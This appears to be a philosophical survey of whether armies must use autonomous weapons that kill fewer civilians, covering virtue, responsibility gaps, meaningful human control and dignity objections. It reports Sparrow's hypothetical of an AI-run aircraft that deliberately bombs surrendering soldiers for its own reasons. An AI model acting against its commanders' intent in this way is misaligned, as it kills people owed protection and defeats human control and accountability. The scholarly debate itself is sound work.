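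Wood and Rebera's test of when to delegate also has a deeper conflict with the duty to civilians. Suppose the commander is well rested and could choose the targets herself, but an autonomous system that she has good reason to trust would kill two civilians where she would kill five. Under the test, she should still choose the targets herself. The three additional people who would die could fairly complain that she would have used the system if she had been tired. Wood and Rebera say at one point that a clear improvement in outcomes can justify using an opaque system. Such an improvement should take priority over keeping her in practice.

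The duty depends on someone's judgment, since no manual can cover every street where a commander might use a weapon. A commander who refuses to launch a weapon because she can't tell how it will behave in a particular street is fulfilling the duty to use discriminating weapons, because she has no good reason to think that this weapon is discriminating.

### Training machines in good habits

Don Howard proposes giving the machines themselves something like virtue. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor works from rules, and nobody can write a rule for every situation. Howard's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* suggests adding a neural network that learns from examples, so that it develops habits of moral response roughly as children do. Arkin's rules would stay in place, and the learned habits would help with cases the rules don't cover.

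Arkin objects that such a network would be a black box. It couldn't reconstruct the reasons for its choices, and its operator couldn't reliably predict what it would do. Howard replies that people are also somewhat unpredictable and often rationalise their choices afterwards, so he sees no reason to demand more of robots.

Howard's reply shows that an army shouldn't reject a machine just because it can't explain its decisions. But the army would still need to test the machine more thoroughly than it tests a recruit, because every copy of a network has the same blind spots, and armies know much less about how a particular network goes wrong than about how people do.

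Howard gives two answers to the worry that people disagree about which morality to teach robots. He says that moral diversity is as valuable among robots as among humans, and that most states have already agreed on the Geneva Conventions for war. The second answer is better, since agreement on the Conventions gives designers a common minimum. But the habits were supposed to cover what the rules leave open, and people still disagree about those cases. Some would want the machine to spare the bathing enemy soldier Graves describes, while others would say that he might kill someone the next day.

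Howard's machines would also need good examples to learn from, and people who could tell when the machines had learned the wrong things. If Vallor is right about deskilling, such people would become scarce. An army that wanted these machines to be virtuous would have to keep training enough virtuous soldiers to teach and test them.

Such a machine might have only what Aristotle would call skill, since it probably could not choose an act for its own sake. But if it behaved as well as a virtuous soldier, the fact that virtue saves lives would no longer be a reason against using it. Whether the people it attacks are owed someone who acts for the right reasons is a separate question.

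### War without virtue

Vallor thinks the loss of soldiers' moral skills would matter "even if civilians do not suffer more direct harm as a result". She compares it to the loss of craft skills. Even if machines could make every beautiful and useful thing that people need, she says, it would be sad if nobody could make such things any more. She thinks moral skills have far more of this intrinsic value than handicrafts do.

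Vallor also lists benefits of military virtue that don't depend on the number of deaths. Such virtue separates soldiers from mercenaries and criminals, helps them live with what they have done, and allows civilians to welcome them home. It may also make peace easier by letting enemies see some honour in each other. In *Armed Robots and Military Virtue*, she argues that armed robots could deprive both soldiers and civilians of such benefits, whether or not the robots reduce casualties.

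These are serious benefits, but most are effects of virtue, so they don't show that virtue is worth having for its own sake. They belong in the comparison alongside lives saved. A bitter peace that leads to another war can kill far more people than a badly chosen bomb, but it is much harder to show that a particular weapon would cause such a peace.

The comparison with craft concerns intrinsic value, but it gives Vallor's argument less support than it needs. People would stop insisting on handmade chairs if those chairs collapsed and killed more people than factory-made ones. Few people regret that the skills of a good executioner are now rare. And soldiers who no longer decided whom to kill could still be brave, kind and fair in the rest of their lives.

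Concern for soldiers' character may even favour replacing them with machines. *A Taste of Armageddon*, an article in the Journal of Military Ethics, treats moral injury as a deterioration of character that just institutions must try to prevent, and asks whether armies must therefore make that replacement. If killing tends to coarsen soldiers, an army that cares about their virtue has a reason to have them kill less.

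Robert Sparrow's *War without virtue?* examines how remotely piloted drones affect soldiers' virtues, one at a time. Drone crews don't need physical courage, because nobody can shoot at them. They can't show much loyalty, which involves risks and sacrifices for comrades, and they may never speak to the troops they support. Honour depends partly on how others see a soldier, but drone crews never meet the enemy or the civilians whose respect they might earn. Mercy requires compassion for a particular person, which Sparrow doubts a video screen can convey. Crews may also be carrying out a distant committee's decision. He fears that people who watch others die and can't properly show mercy will become callous.

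His point about honour includes an argument about how wars start. If fighting takes courage, soldiers will fight only for causes they think worth the risk. Without that risk, governments may find it easier to wage war. This argument is again about lives, and whether it is true depends on how governments behave.

Sparrow considers the objection that if drones save the lives of soldiers and civilians, "then so much the worse for the virtues!" He grants that this has some force, but answers that future wars will still need soldiers on the ground, who may lack the virtues by then. He adds that warrior codes have long restrained young men with terrifying weapons, and warns against giving up the codes without being very confident that their replacement will work as well. So when he weighs virtue against lives, even Sparrow defends it mainly as a way to limit the horror of war.

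### Whether drone crews can be brave

In February 2013 the US Defense Department announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal, open to drone operators, that would have ranked above the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart. After an outcry, the department cancelled the medal that April. The philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick later defended drone crews' courage against critics such as Sparrow. He argued that the critics defined courage too narrowly, as facing bodily injury, when people also need it to face psychological and moral dangers. He also thought they overlooked the dangers drone crews do face.

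Sparrow (2015), in *Martial and moral courage in tele-operated warfare*, concedes that drone crews who know their job can harm them psychologically may need courage to do it. Two studies of the US Air Force had found that drone crews suffer such harm at rates comparable to those of pilots who fly in their aircraft. Sparrow also accepts that a crew member who refuses an order to fire on people who look like civilians risks career and reputation, and shows moral courage.

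But Sparrow doesn't think trauma proves that killing took moral courage at the time. Some people are traumatised later because they remember feeling untroubled. In the accounts he found, some operators struggled over what they did and others were eager to attack. Howard is more sympathetic to the crews and disputes that distance dehumanises them, because they may watch a target for hours and come to know his wife and children, while an infantryman may only glimpse the enemy across a hazy field.

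Sparrow's main reply is that the crews' courage isn't especially martial. Military chaplains and medics also risk psychological harm, and nobody calls their courage martial. If an enemy could strike the base, the pilots would need physical courage to come to work, but so would the janitors. The willingness to kill while fully aware of what it means may be a distinctively martial kind of moral courage. Yet crews will mostly need moral courage to refuse to kill. Sparrow notes that this would make conscientious objectors the bravest of all, and their courage is hardly martial. Kirkpatrick answered in *Reply to Sparrow* (2015), whose subtitle contrasts martial courage with "merely courage".

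The dispute over whether a pilot's courage is martial matters for medals and for how soldiers see themselves, but it has little bearing on which weapon an army should use. The family next door to a target needs a pilot who would refuse an order to fire on them, whether or not that courage counts as martial. Sparrow and Kirkpatrick largely agree that crews can show the courage required. Sparrow even thinks crews are better placed to refuse than soldiers in the field, because the military records what crews see and do, and commanders know it.

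Armies may need to change the list of virtues they teach. Peter Olsthoorn argues in *Ethics for Drone Operators* (2021) that honour, courage and loyalty still dominate such lists, although they aren't particularly relevant to some military work today. Patience and a willingness to admit doubt would probably do more for the people a drone crew is watching.

### Whether civilians should bear the cost

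Some people think that moral harms of this kind can outweigh better decisions about whom to kill. *Rosa's Dystopia* (2013), an opinion piece from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that drones with artificial intelligence may one day make such decisions better than people. But it argues that the wider moral harm of making them the mainstay of the US military would far outweigh the benefit.

Suppose a commander can attack a headquarters with a weapon that leaves every decision to her soldiers and would kill five civilians, or with an autonomous one that would kill two. The choice would not affect later strikes, the peace, or how often her country goes to war. The only reason to choose the first weapon is that her soldiers would exercise justice and mercy in using it. If she chose it, she would have to tell the families of the three additional victims that their relatives died so that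 her soldiers could remain good people.

It is hard to see how a just or merciful person could choose the first weapon for that reason. Justice concerns what others are owed, and mercy concerns their suffering. A commander who lets three more people die to preserve these traits in her soldiers is focusing on the soldiers' character when she should be focusing on the people near the headquarters. Aristotle's condition that a virtuous person chooses the right act for its own sake also counts against her.

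The intrinsic worth of virtue still matters. Soldiers may accept danger to themselves to fight in a way they can respect. A government may spend money to keep soldiers making decisions, as long as civilians are no worse off. If two weapons would kill equally few people, an army has a reason to choose the one that leaves more judgment to its soldiers, even if it costs somewhat more.

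## The objection that no one would be responsible

When a soldier kills someone he should have spared, a court can try him, and the victim's family can ask him why he did it. If an autonomous weapon did the same, there might be nobody to try or to ask. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that this makes it unethical to use such weapons in war. If so, using them is forbidden even when they would kill fewer civilians, and militaries can have no duty to adopt them.

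### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knows that the soldiers are surrendering and bombs them for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much, or to avenge other robots. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow then argues as follows:

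1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, the candidates are its designers, the commander who sent it and the machine.
3. The designers are not responsible if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. And the more it learns from experience, the less they can predict or control it. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
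4. The commander is not responsible, because her orders influence what the machine does without determining it.
5. The machine is not responsible, because only something that can suffer can be a fit subject for punishment.
6. So nobody is responsible, and armies may not use the weapon.

Sparrow argues that a machine that could suffer in the relevant way would be a moral person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would gain nothing. He compares less advanced autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't control them but not mature enough to answer for what they do. Holding no one responsible would be unfair to the victims, but if an army declared that the commander would take the blame, it would sometimes unfairly punish an officer for something she could not control.

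The argument exempts some weapons that find their own targets. Sparrow compares the autonomous weapons of 2007 to long-range artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He also accepts that having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he doubts that armies would keep requiring approval once faster combat and jammed communications made it a handicap.

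### Whether each step holds

Sparrow bases his first premise on respect. He says that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The premise also has a practical basis, since courts can't prosecute war crimes if they can't identify the criminals. But Sparrow allows for accidents, and objects only to weapons for which it is "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible for the casualties. If 99 of every 100 people a weapon kills are soldiers whom its commander meant to kill, someone is responsible for nearly all of its casualties. To object to such a weapon, Sparrow needs a stricter premise, that someone must be responsible for nearly all of its wrongful casualties.

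Few people would hold today's weapons themselves responsible, though The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the idea of punishing robots seriously. The claim that designers would not be responsible is weaker than it looks as support for the objection, because if a manufacturer warns an army about a fault and the army uses the weapon anyway, the army becomes responsible, as Sparrow himself says. The objection therefore depends mostly on showing that the commander would not be responsible.

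Sparrow concedes that if autonomy only made a weapon unpredictable, the commander would be responsible, as commanders are for artillery. He thinks autonomy must involve something more, because people expect smart weapons to be more reliable than dumb ones, but he admits that the nature of this extra element remains "somewhat mysterious".

Unless the objection can be made clearer, a commander seems responsible for the risk she knowingly takes when she launches a weapon. Suppose tests show that the weapon attacks the wrong people on one mission in 50, and she launches it 50 times. She can't predict which mission will go wrong, but she knows that at least one probably will. If the risk was unreasonable, she is to blame for the deaths. If it was reasonable, she isn't to blame, but she can still tell the families who decided to take it and why.

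Sparrow's worry about fairness applies better to a commander who did not know the risk, but in that case someone did wrong before the launch. If the manufacturer hid the test results, the manufacturer is to blame. If nobody had any idea how the weapon would behave, those who put it into service were reckless.

According to Luke Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026), Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 with drones that their operators could no longer control. Software guided the drones towards fuel canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three civilians when it exploded near them as they ran for shelter. Moffett calls this the first reported use of such weapons against civilians, and thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime.

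There seems to be no responsibility gap here, because people chose what the drones would look for and sent them into a city with no means of calling them back. Ukraine may never find or arrest those people, but it has the same difficulty with people who launch ordinary missiles. Sparrow could rightly reply that these drones are nothing like his vengeful aircraft, but then his argument doesn't apply to the autonomous weapons now in use.

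### Simpson and Müller on tolerated failure

Simpson and Müller accept that some killings fall into the kind of responsibility gap Sparrow describes. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a British toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children committed. It is negligent to give someone a task they aren't competent to do, even if they are nearly competent, as when a learner is allowed to drive alone. So people who send out a machine that is only nearly competent to choose its own targets are responsible for its unjust killings.

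A weapon may also be good enough to use and still make mistakes. Simpson and Müller borrow the idea of a tolerance level from engineering. A bridge must meet a standard of reliability that depends on what it costs to build, how useful it is and who would suffer if it fell. Officials set the standard and inspect the work, engineers must build to it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, nobody may be to blame, because the money needed to make it withstand such a flood could do more good elsewhere.

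Suppose human crews who attack enemy vehicles hit a civilian vehicle by mistake in 3 out of 100 attacks. Engineers can build an autonomous weapon that makes this mistake in 1 out of 100, but only in open country. A regulator sets the tolerance level at 1 in 100 and licenses the weapon for open country. The army makes 1,000 attacks a year.

| What happens | Mistaken attacks a year | Who is to blame |
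|---|---|---|
| Everyone does their part | 10 | Nobody |
| The regulator, in a hurry, licenses a version that errs in 2 attacks out of 100 | 20 | The regulator, for the additional 10 |
| The maker skips tests and delivers a weapon that errs in 4 out of 100 | 40 | The maker, for the additional 30 |
| A commander makes 100 of the attacks in a town, where the weapon errs in 20 out of 100 | 29 | The commander, for the 20 in the town |

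The hurried regulator is to blame even though its weapon makes fewer mistakes than human crews would, because a better one was available. When the maker is at fault, nobody can tell which 30 of the 40 mistakes it caused. Simpson and Müller point out that some drugs raise the same difficulty, since one patient's hallucinations don't show whether a malaria pill causes them too often. A victim's family would know only that there was a three in four chance the maker's negligence caused the attack. A court could still punish the maker for skipping the tests.

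Nobody is to blame for the remaining ten mistakes. Simpson and Müller admit that this is a gap, but someone can be responsible for a harm without being to blame for it. A company that sells a useful drug with known side effects may owe compensation to the people it harms, even though it was right to sell the drug. A state could likewise owe the victims of those ten attacks compensation and an explanation.

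### Whether the risk is fair

If some mistakes are nobody's fault, the question is whether an army may impose the risk of them on enemy civilians, who never agreed to it, while the weapon makes its own soldiers safer. Simpson and Müller compare this to a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads have cars and all the other animals have to walk. In that world, someone would be to blame every time a pedestrian was run over.

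They use an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 of them are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, reducing the expected deaths to 20. A second cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. The expected deaths fall to 11, but the policy seems wrong because it endangers some people for the benefit of others. A third policy removes the risk entirely for half the population and halves it for the rest. The expected deaths fall to 10, and although the benefits are unequal, everyone is safer than before.

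Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can be like the third policy. The attacker's soldiers would escape the risk, and enemy civilians would face less of it than from human forces. The civilians would be like villagers living below a new dam, who are better off if a burst is less likely to kill them than the floods the dam prevents. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the weapons endanger civilians less than all-human forces would, and that the danger be as low as is technologically feasible. They conclude that governments should regulate such weapons rather than ban them.

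This is a good answer to Sparrow, but it depends heavily on the regulator. People who use a bridge can usually vote out a government that lets it collapse, but enemy civilians can't vote in the attacker's elections. The regulator would also be under pressure from its own country's army. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold badly governed states to account, but well-governed states at war may need supervision too.

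Testing is also demanding, because testers would need about 300 realistic trials without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon errs in fewer than 1 attack in 100. And civilians are safer only if the army doesn't make many more attacks because it has the weapon. Simpson and Müller acknowledge the worry that such weapons could make war more likely, and do not claim to have settled it.

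### The commander's share

Kevin Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* gives a different reply, based on how armies already assign blame. On Sparrow's strict account of autonomy, nobody else is responsible for what an autonomous agent does. Schieman answers that no soldier has ever been autonomous in that sense, because soldiers fight for their country's ends under someone's command, so responsibility for killing in war is always shared.

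His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. Green and other soldiers left their post to rape and murder a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer al-Janabi, and Green also killed her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had waived its rules on criminal records to enlist him. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill people. On a form that asked about his interests, he wrote that he had none "other than killing Iraqis". None of this reduces his guilt, but Schieman thinks Green's leaders were also to blame for leaving him on duty despite such strong evidence that he could not be trusted to kill only combatants. A commander's incompetence can be a moral failing even if she meant no harm.

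The same reasoning applies to a commander who keeps using a weapon after it has proved unable to distinguish civilians from soldiers. The commander would be negligent, as Green's leaders were, but there seems to be no counterpart to Green, who was a murderer. This isn't a gap in responsibility, because if a machine killed the family through a fault that its commander ignored, nobody would have murdered them and there would be no murderer to punish.

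Legal accounts of responsibility need more adjustment than moral ones. Command responsibility normally makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine can't commit a crime, so courts would have to base liability on the commander's own wrongdoing or on new rules.

Responsibility can also mean something milder than criminal guilt. Lukas Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), describes a naval captain who is asleep when her crew negligently collides with another ship. She loses her command because she was responsible for having a crew that could sail safely without her. Sparrow worries about punishing officers for what they couldn't control, and imprisoning them for it would be unjust. Removing an officer from a post she accepted on those terms is much less unfair.

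Shared responsibility can still become an excuse. Filler describes a "moral car wash", in which layers of calculation make leaders feel that the software authorised a killing, not them. He would hold developers responsible for foreseeable design flaws, operators for judgments about the situation, commanders for the decision to use the weapon, and states for the legal framework. Each person would be fully responsible for their own part, whereas Erich Riesen's idea is to spread blame to make it lighter.

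### Meaningful human control

Many critics would rather prevent the responsibility gap than assign blame after a death, so they demand meaningful human control. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013 and applied it to "individual attacks". Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that this strong version amounts to a ban, because a weapon is by definition not autonomous if a person must control each attack as it happens. The rule would also forbid the largely uncontroversial systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

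Wood thinks people can control a weapon by deciding in advance what it can do. They can limit its range, make it switch itself off after an hour, choose the area it searches and specify what its sensors must detect before it fires. For instance, if an anti-tank weapon may mistake bulldozers or tractors for tanks, its users might send it only to places without building sites, or only at night, when farmers have parked their tractors. If it still hits a bulldozer, they are responsible for having taken a risk they knew about.

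Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand over their will. By this test, a weapon that nobody supervises may be under better control than software that recommends targets to an officer. Whoever launches the weapon has to think about where it will go and what it might hit, while the officer may just agree with the computer, as reports from Gaza suggest has happened. Sparrow made a similar point in 2007 about pilots who rely on a computer to tell friends from enemies.

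Wood's account makes clear whom to blame but doesn't set a high standard for control. He says someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and is using that control negligently. In that sense, the Russians who sent drones into Zaporizhzhia were in control too. Control of this kind makes people answerable but doesn't protect anyone. Wood also requires users to understand a weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, and that requirement provides the protection.

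He also rules out weapons that keep learning after launch, which are close to the machines Sparrow had in mind, so the two disagree less than they first appear to.

Christian Marxsen's *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* (2026) reports that states have failed to agree on either a ban or a convention to regulate AI in weapons, and that human control still needs a more precise definition. The United Nations expert group on these weapons now prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which is compatible with Wood's view.

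### Whether refusing can be irresponsible

Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London thinks much of this discussion is too narrow. In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), she argued that ethics is disappearing from wars fought at machine speed. Her September 2026 essay in Ethics & International Affairs, *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return. For Schwarz, being responsible means answering to other people and seeing those affected by force as humans rather than data points. She argues that projects to build "responsible AI" mostly aim at legal compliance, though an act can be lawful without being ethical. She wants people to ask instead whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future.

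Filler agrees that responsibility stays with humans and goes beyond obeying the law, but he thinks this responsibility can also be a reason not to refuse AI. A commander who rejects a more precise system because an older method feels morally safer may have "dirty hands" too, since she accepts deaths she could have avoided.

However, Filler describes the new system as "less proven", which makes it harder to say that she could have avoided them. Suppose the old method will kill 10 civilians, while the new one will kill 5 if it works as promised and 40 if it doesn't. If the chance of failure is 1 in 5, the new method's expected toll is 12, and she is right to refuse it. If better testing reduces that chance to 1 in 20, the expected toll falls to about 7, and refusing becomes hard to defend. The two methods have the same expected toll when the chance of failure is 1 in 7. An army that refuses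 to run the tests can't excuse itself for long by saying it doesn't know how likely the new system is to fail.

Filler's argument is stronger for a duty to use more discriminating weapons, while Schwarz's question matters more for a duty to buy or develop them. A commander choosing between two weapons can do little about whether the world becomes more violent, but she can affect how many people nearby die. A ministry deciding whether to develop a weapon has to consider how it and other governments will use it.

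### Forbid the weapon or fix the institutions

In the earlier example, human crews made 30 mistaken attacks a year and the properly licensed weapon made 10. Some of the crews' mistakes would be careless, so someone would be to blame for them. But people who live near a target would probably not accept three times the risk of a mistaken attack in return for a better chance that someone goes to prison for it. Sparrow's premise is meant to show respect for the victims, but choosing the method more likely to kill them does not seem to respect them.

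Institutions can provide most of what the victims' families are owed. A state can record who set the tolerance level, who tested the weapon and who launched it. It can also investigate deaths, pay compensation and punish those who broke the rules. If a state could do these things and doesn't, it is at fault, and the remedy is to start doing them.

These institutions also affect how many people die. If nobody is punished for skipping tests, makers are more likely to skip them, and without those tests the weapon in the example would make 40 mistaken attacks a year instead of 10, which is more than the human crews make. An army that keeps no record of who approved what probably has no reliable record of its weapon's mistakes either. If so, it has no good reason to believe that the weapon is more discriminating, and therefore no duty to use it.

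Sparrow's objection is strongest against a machine that keeps changing its own aims in the field. A regulator could not license it with any confidence, because tests done in March might reveal little about how it would behave in June. Armies should not use such a machine near civilians, but mainly because nobody can know whom it will kill, not because nobody would be responsible. By 2016, Sparrow was basing his call for a ban on respect instead, and he thought the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves was weaker than critics had sometimes claimed.

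## The objection that a machine cannot respect those it kills

Many people would think it wrong to let an autonomous weapon kill even if it could tell soldiers from civilians better than any crew and everyone knew who answered for its mistakes. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called such machines "morally repugnant". Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, warns against relying on disgust alone, since people can be disgusted by harmless things and feel nothing about serious wrongs. Philosophers have therefore looked for an argument that would justify the reaction.

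Suppose again that weapon A kills 80 civilians over 100 strikes and weapon B kills 30, and that A is a bomber with a crew while B is an autonomous aircraft. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, call an objection deontological if it would count against autonomous weapons even when they win a just war with the fewest casualties. If such an objection succeeds and nothing can outweigh it, the army must either use A, which kills 50 more civilians, or call off the strikes.

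### Who may decide to kill

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that nobody can hand the authority to kill to an automated process. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing someone is arbitrary, and so violates the right to life, unless a person has considered whether that killing is justified.
2. Commanders may pass the authority to kill to subordinates, because subordinates are responsible people who can consider this for themselves.
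3. A machine is not a responsible person.
4. So nobody may pass the authority to a machine, however few mistakes it makes.

Asaro compares letting a machine decide whom to kill with letting one decide a trial. He thinks the right to due process is essentially a right to question the rules and appeal to human understanding, so a program could not replace a judge even if its verdicts were more accurate.

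But enemy soldiers don't get a hearing in war. A rifleman who fires at a figure on a ridge usually considers little more than whether it is an enemy soldier. If that is enough to respect the person he kills, a commander can consider the same thing before launching an autonomous weapon at a position full of enemy soldiers. Leveringhaus calls the decision to attack the position the macro-choice, and the selection of one soldier rather than another the micro-choice. The commander leaves only the micro-choice to the weapon, and a mortar crew shelling a trench leaves it to chance.

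Asaro would let a more accurate machine advise a person, who would still decide. This probably helps civilians when there is time and a working radio link. But when B has no link, his principle conflicts with the duty to civilians. If the army uses A instead, its crew can consider every strike, as Asaro requires, but 50 more civilians will die. His principle requires the army to accept those deaths or not attack.

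### Respect between enemies

Robert Sparrow's 2016 argument starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that people must treat even their enemies as people. In the simplest version, no human decides whether the robot's target lives or dies, so nobody has treated the target as a person. But Sparrow grants that a robot with no real agency may be just a tool, in which case the officer who launched it did the killing. So he relies on a different version:

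1. Soldiers must not treat their enemies in ways that express contempt for their humanity.
2. What expresses contempt depends partly on what people generally take it to express.
3. Most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt for that person's life.
4. So it is wrong to send robots to kill people, even if the robots never attack the wrong person.

Mutilating a dead enemy causes no suffering, yet nearly everyone regards it as a war crime, so Sparrow is right that some acts are wrong because of what they express. Skerker and colleagues are unconvinced that this applies to robots. They point out that poison gas, napalm and other weapons people consider evil in themselves are cruel to their victims, whereas a robot need not be.

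Concern about what an act expresses can also justify only so much. If the enemy had hidden a bomb inside a corpse, few people would object to cutting the body open to save everyone in the street. The rule against mutilation is very strict partly because breaking it almost never saves anyone, whereas using B in the example saves 50 people.

Christof Heyns, a human-rights lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. In his view, a weapon that kills by algorithm reduces a person to a data point, and the victim can't appeal to the weapon's humanity. Unlike Sparrow's argument, this one doesn't depend on what most people feel.

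Much ordinary killing in war is as impersonal as killing by a machine. Leveringhaus points out that a mortar crew may never know which enemy soldier it killed, or why that one died rather than another. Critics could answer that the crew at least understands what a life is worth. But Leveringhaus doubts that NATO's high-flying pilots over Kosovo, who never saw their targets, had the value of life at the front of their minds. A human killer does not guarantee a dignified death either. When soldiers kill in a rage, the killing is worse if they understand exactly what they are taking from their victims.

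### The sociopath who follows orders

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines lack two things that decisions about killing require. One is moral judgment, which they think nobody can reduce to a set of rules. The other is the ability to act for the right reasons, and their argument about it has four steps:

1. Anyone who decides whether a person lives or dies must act for the right reasons.
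2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness too.
3. Machines have no such mental states.
4. So machines should not make these decisions, even if they choose exactly as a good soldier would.

The claim about rules is much weaker now that many AI systems learn from examples and can handle cases for which nobody wrote a rule. These systems may still make moral mistakes, as people do. Skerker and colleagues add that a machine with poor moral judgment could still follow the laws of war as well as soldiers do. For example, it might be less likely to mistake a camera for a gun or to react a moment too late.

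Better performance doesn't answer the claim about reasons. To support it, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a sociopath who joins an army defending its country from invasion. He obeys his orders and the laws of war and kills scores of enemy soldiers, but he doesn't care about their suffering. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that anyone troubled by sending this man to war should be equally troubled by sending a machine.

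Sending him is troubling, but surely part of the worry is that he might break the rules when nobody is watching. If he were certain to follow them, and would kill 30 civilians in operations where his comrades would kill 80, civilians living near the targets would have strong reason to want the army to send him. Skerker and colleagues also concede that a machine that can't act for good reasons can't act out of hatred either. If most soldiers killed for bad reasons, a concern for right reasons would favour machines.

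In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) accuses critics of a double standard. A driverless car may also have to make a life-or-death decision, for example when it can't avoid hitting someone, and it has no moral reasons for its choice either. Yet most people welcome such cars if they make roads safer. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that cars serve peaceful purposes and would seldom make lethal decisions, whereas weapons would make them all the time. They add that perhaps no autonomous system can meet the high standard required for such decisions.

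Dombrovszki answers that combatants are legitimate targets, so a fair comparison would count only the civilians that each machine kills by accident. This assumes that it is acceptable for a machine to kill soldiers, which is the point in dispute. The comparison is more useful for civilians. A civilian who dies as a side effect of B's attack on a barracks is in a similar position to a pedestrian. Nobody selected her to die, and she most needs the machine to kill fewer people. The comparison fits less well if B attacks her because it mistook her for a soldier.

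### What soldiers agree to

Skerker and colleagues explain the aversion to killer robots by what soldiers owe each other. They treat enlisting as though it included an agreement with future enemies:

1. Soldiers who enlist give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. This lets each army defend its own people.
2. They give up this right only to those who can have duties in return, and having duties requires an understanding of what a human life is worth.
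3. A machine can't understand this, because it has no life of its own to value and can't fear death.
4. An officer who has permission to attack can't pass that permission to a machine, just as an accountant may not send a client's confidential papers to another firm.
5. So an officer who sends a machine to choose and kill enemy soldiers wrongs them.

On this account, the comparison with rifles and missiles fails because a soldier chooses a rifle's target, while an autonomous weapon chooses its own. Skerker and colleagues think an army would also wrong its enemies by attacking them with trained dogs, children or sadistic killers.

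Some proponents of this objection grant that a simple autonomous weapon is only a means by which a person kills. They object to future machines that can follow the laws of war but still aren't moral agents. Oddly, this means engineers could make a permissible weapon impermissible by improving it to recognise surrender and estimate civilian harm. The soldiers it attacked could surrender more safely than before, yet they would have a new complaint.

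The comparison with the accountant is also less helpful than it seems. Accountants may not send the papers to another firm, but they may use software to analyse them, and nobody thinks the client has to waive any rights in favour of the software. Skerker and colleagues would say that a sophisticated weapon is more like the other firm, because it does the targeting itself. But they argue that the weapon lacks understanding and so is not a moral agent, and this lack of understanding makes it seem more like the software.

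The argument also assumes that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight, whoever started the war. Many philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, reject this. If soldiers in an unjust invasion are liable to attack because of the threat they pose, defenders don't need their permission. Skerker and colleagues want to explain why many people find killer robots grotesque, not to convert such critics. They set conscripts aside as needing a more complex argument.

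They do extend the agreement to civilians. In their view, civilians who want their own army to defend them must accept some risk from the enemy's army, as long as it attacks only military targets and civilian deaths are proportionate. But civilians accept this risk only from people who understand what lives are worth and so will weigh them "with an appropriate reluctance".

This extension bears most directly on the duty to spare civilians, and it is hard to defend. Skerker and colleagues work out the terms of the agreement partly by asking which rules serve everyone's interests. Civilians on both sides would be safer if both armies used B. It is hard to see why they would insist on A and accept more than two and a half times the risk of death so that the people who killed them would feel reluctant about it.

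*Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war* (Brand, 2023) argues for a ban that no advance in AI could make unnecessary. A civilian who demands that soldiers spare her must accept that they could demand the same if they changed places. Brand thinks a machine can never change places with a person, because it isn't concerned with mortality as people are. But a bomb can't change places with anyone either. The civilian makes her demand of the people who launch the weapon, and they could change places with her.

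### The chance to hold fire

Leveringhaus is unpersuaded by the arguments from responsibility and dignity, but he thinks that using a machine to kill removes the last chance for anyone to change their mind. Soldiers can refuse to fire, even under orders, and pity or mercy sometimes leads them to spare an enemy who has done nothing except be in the wrong place. An autonomous weapon that has picked its target will carry out its program.

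Because this argument doesn't claim that the weapon violates anyone's rights, Leveringhaus accepts that saving many lives could outweigh it, though he puts the burden of proof on those who want to use such weapons.

In the example, B meets that burden easily. A's crews kill an average of 0.8 civilians per strike, so they would have to refuse more than 62 of every 100 strikes to kill as few civilians as B does, and no army could plan on so many refusals. But if B killed 78 civilians instead of 30, A's crews would kill fewer than B by refusing just three strikes.

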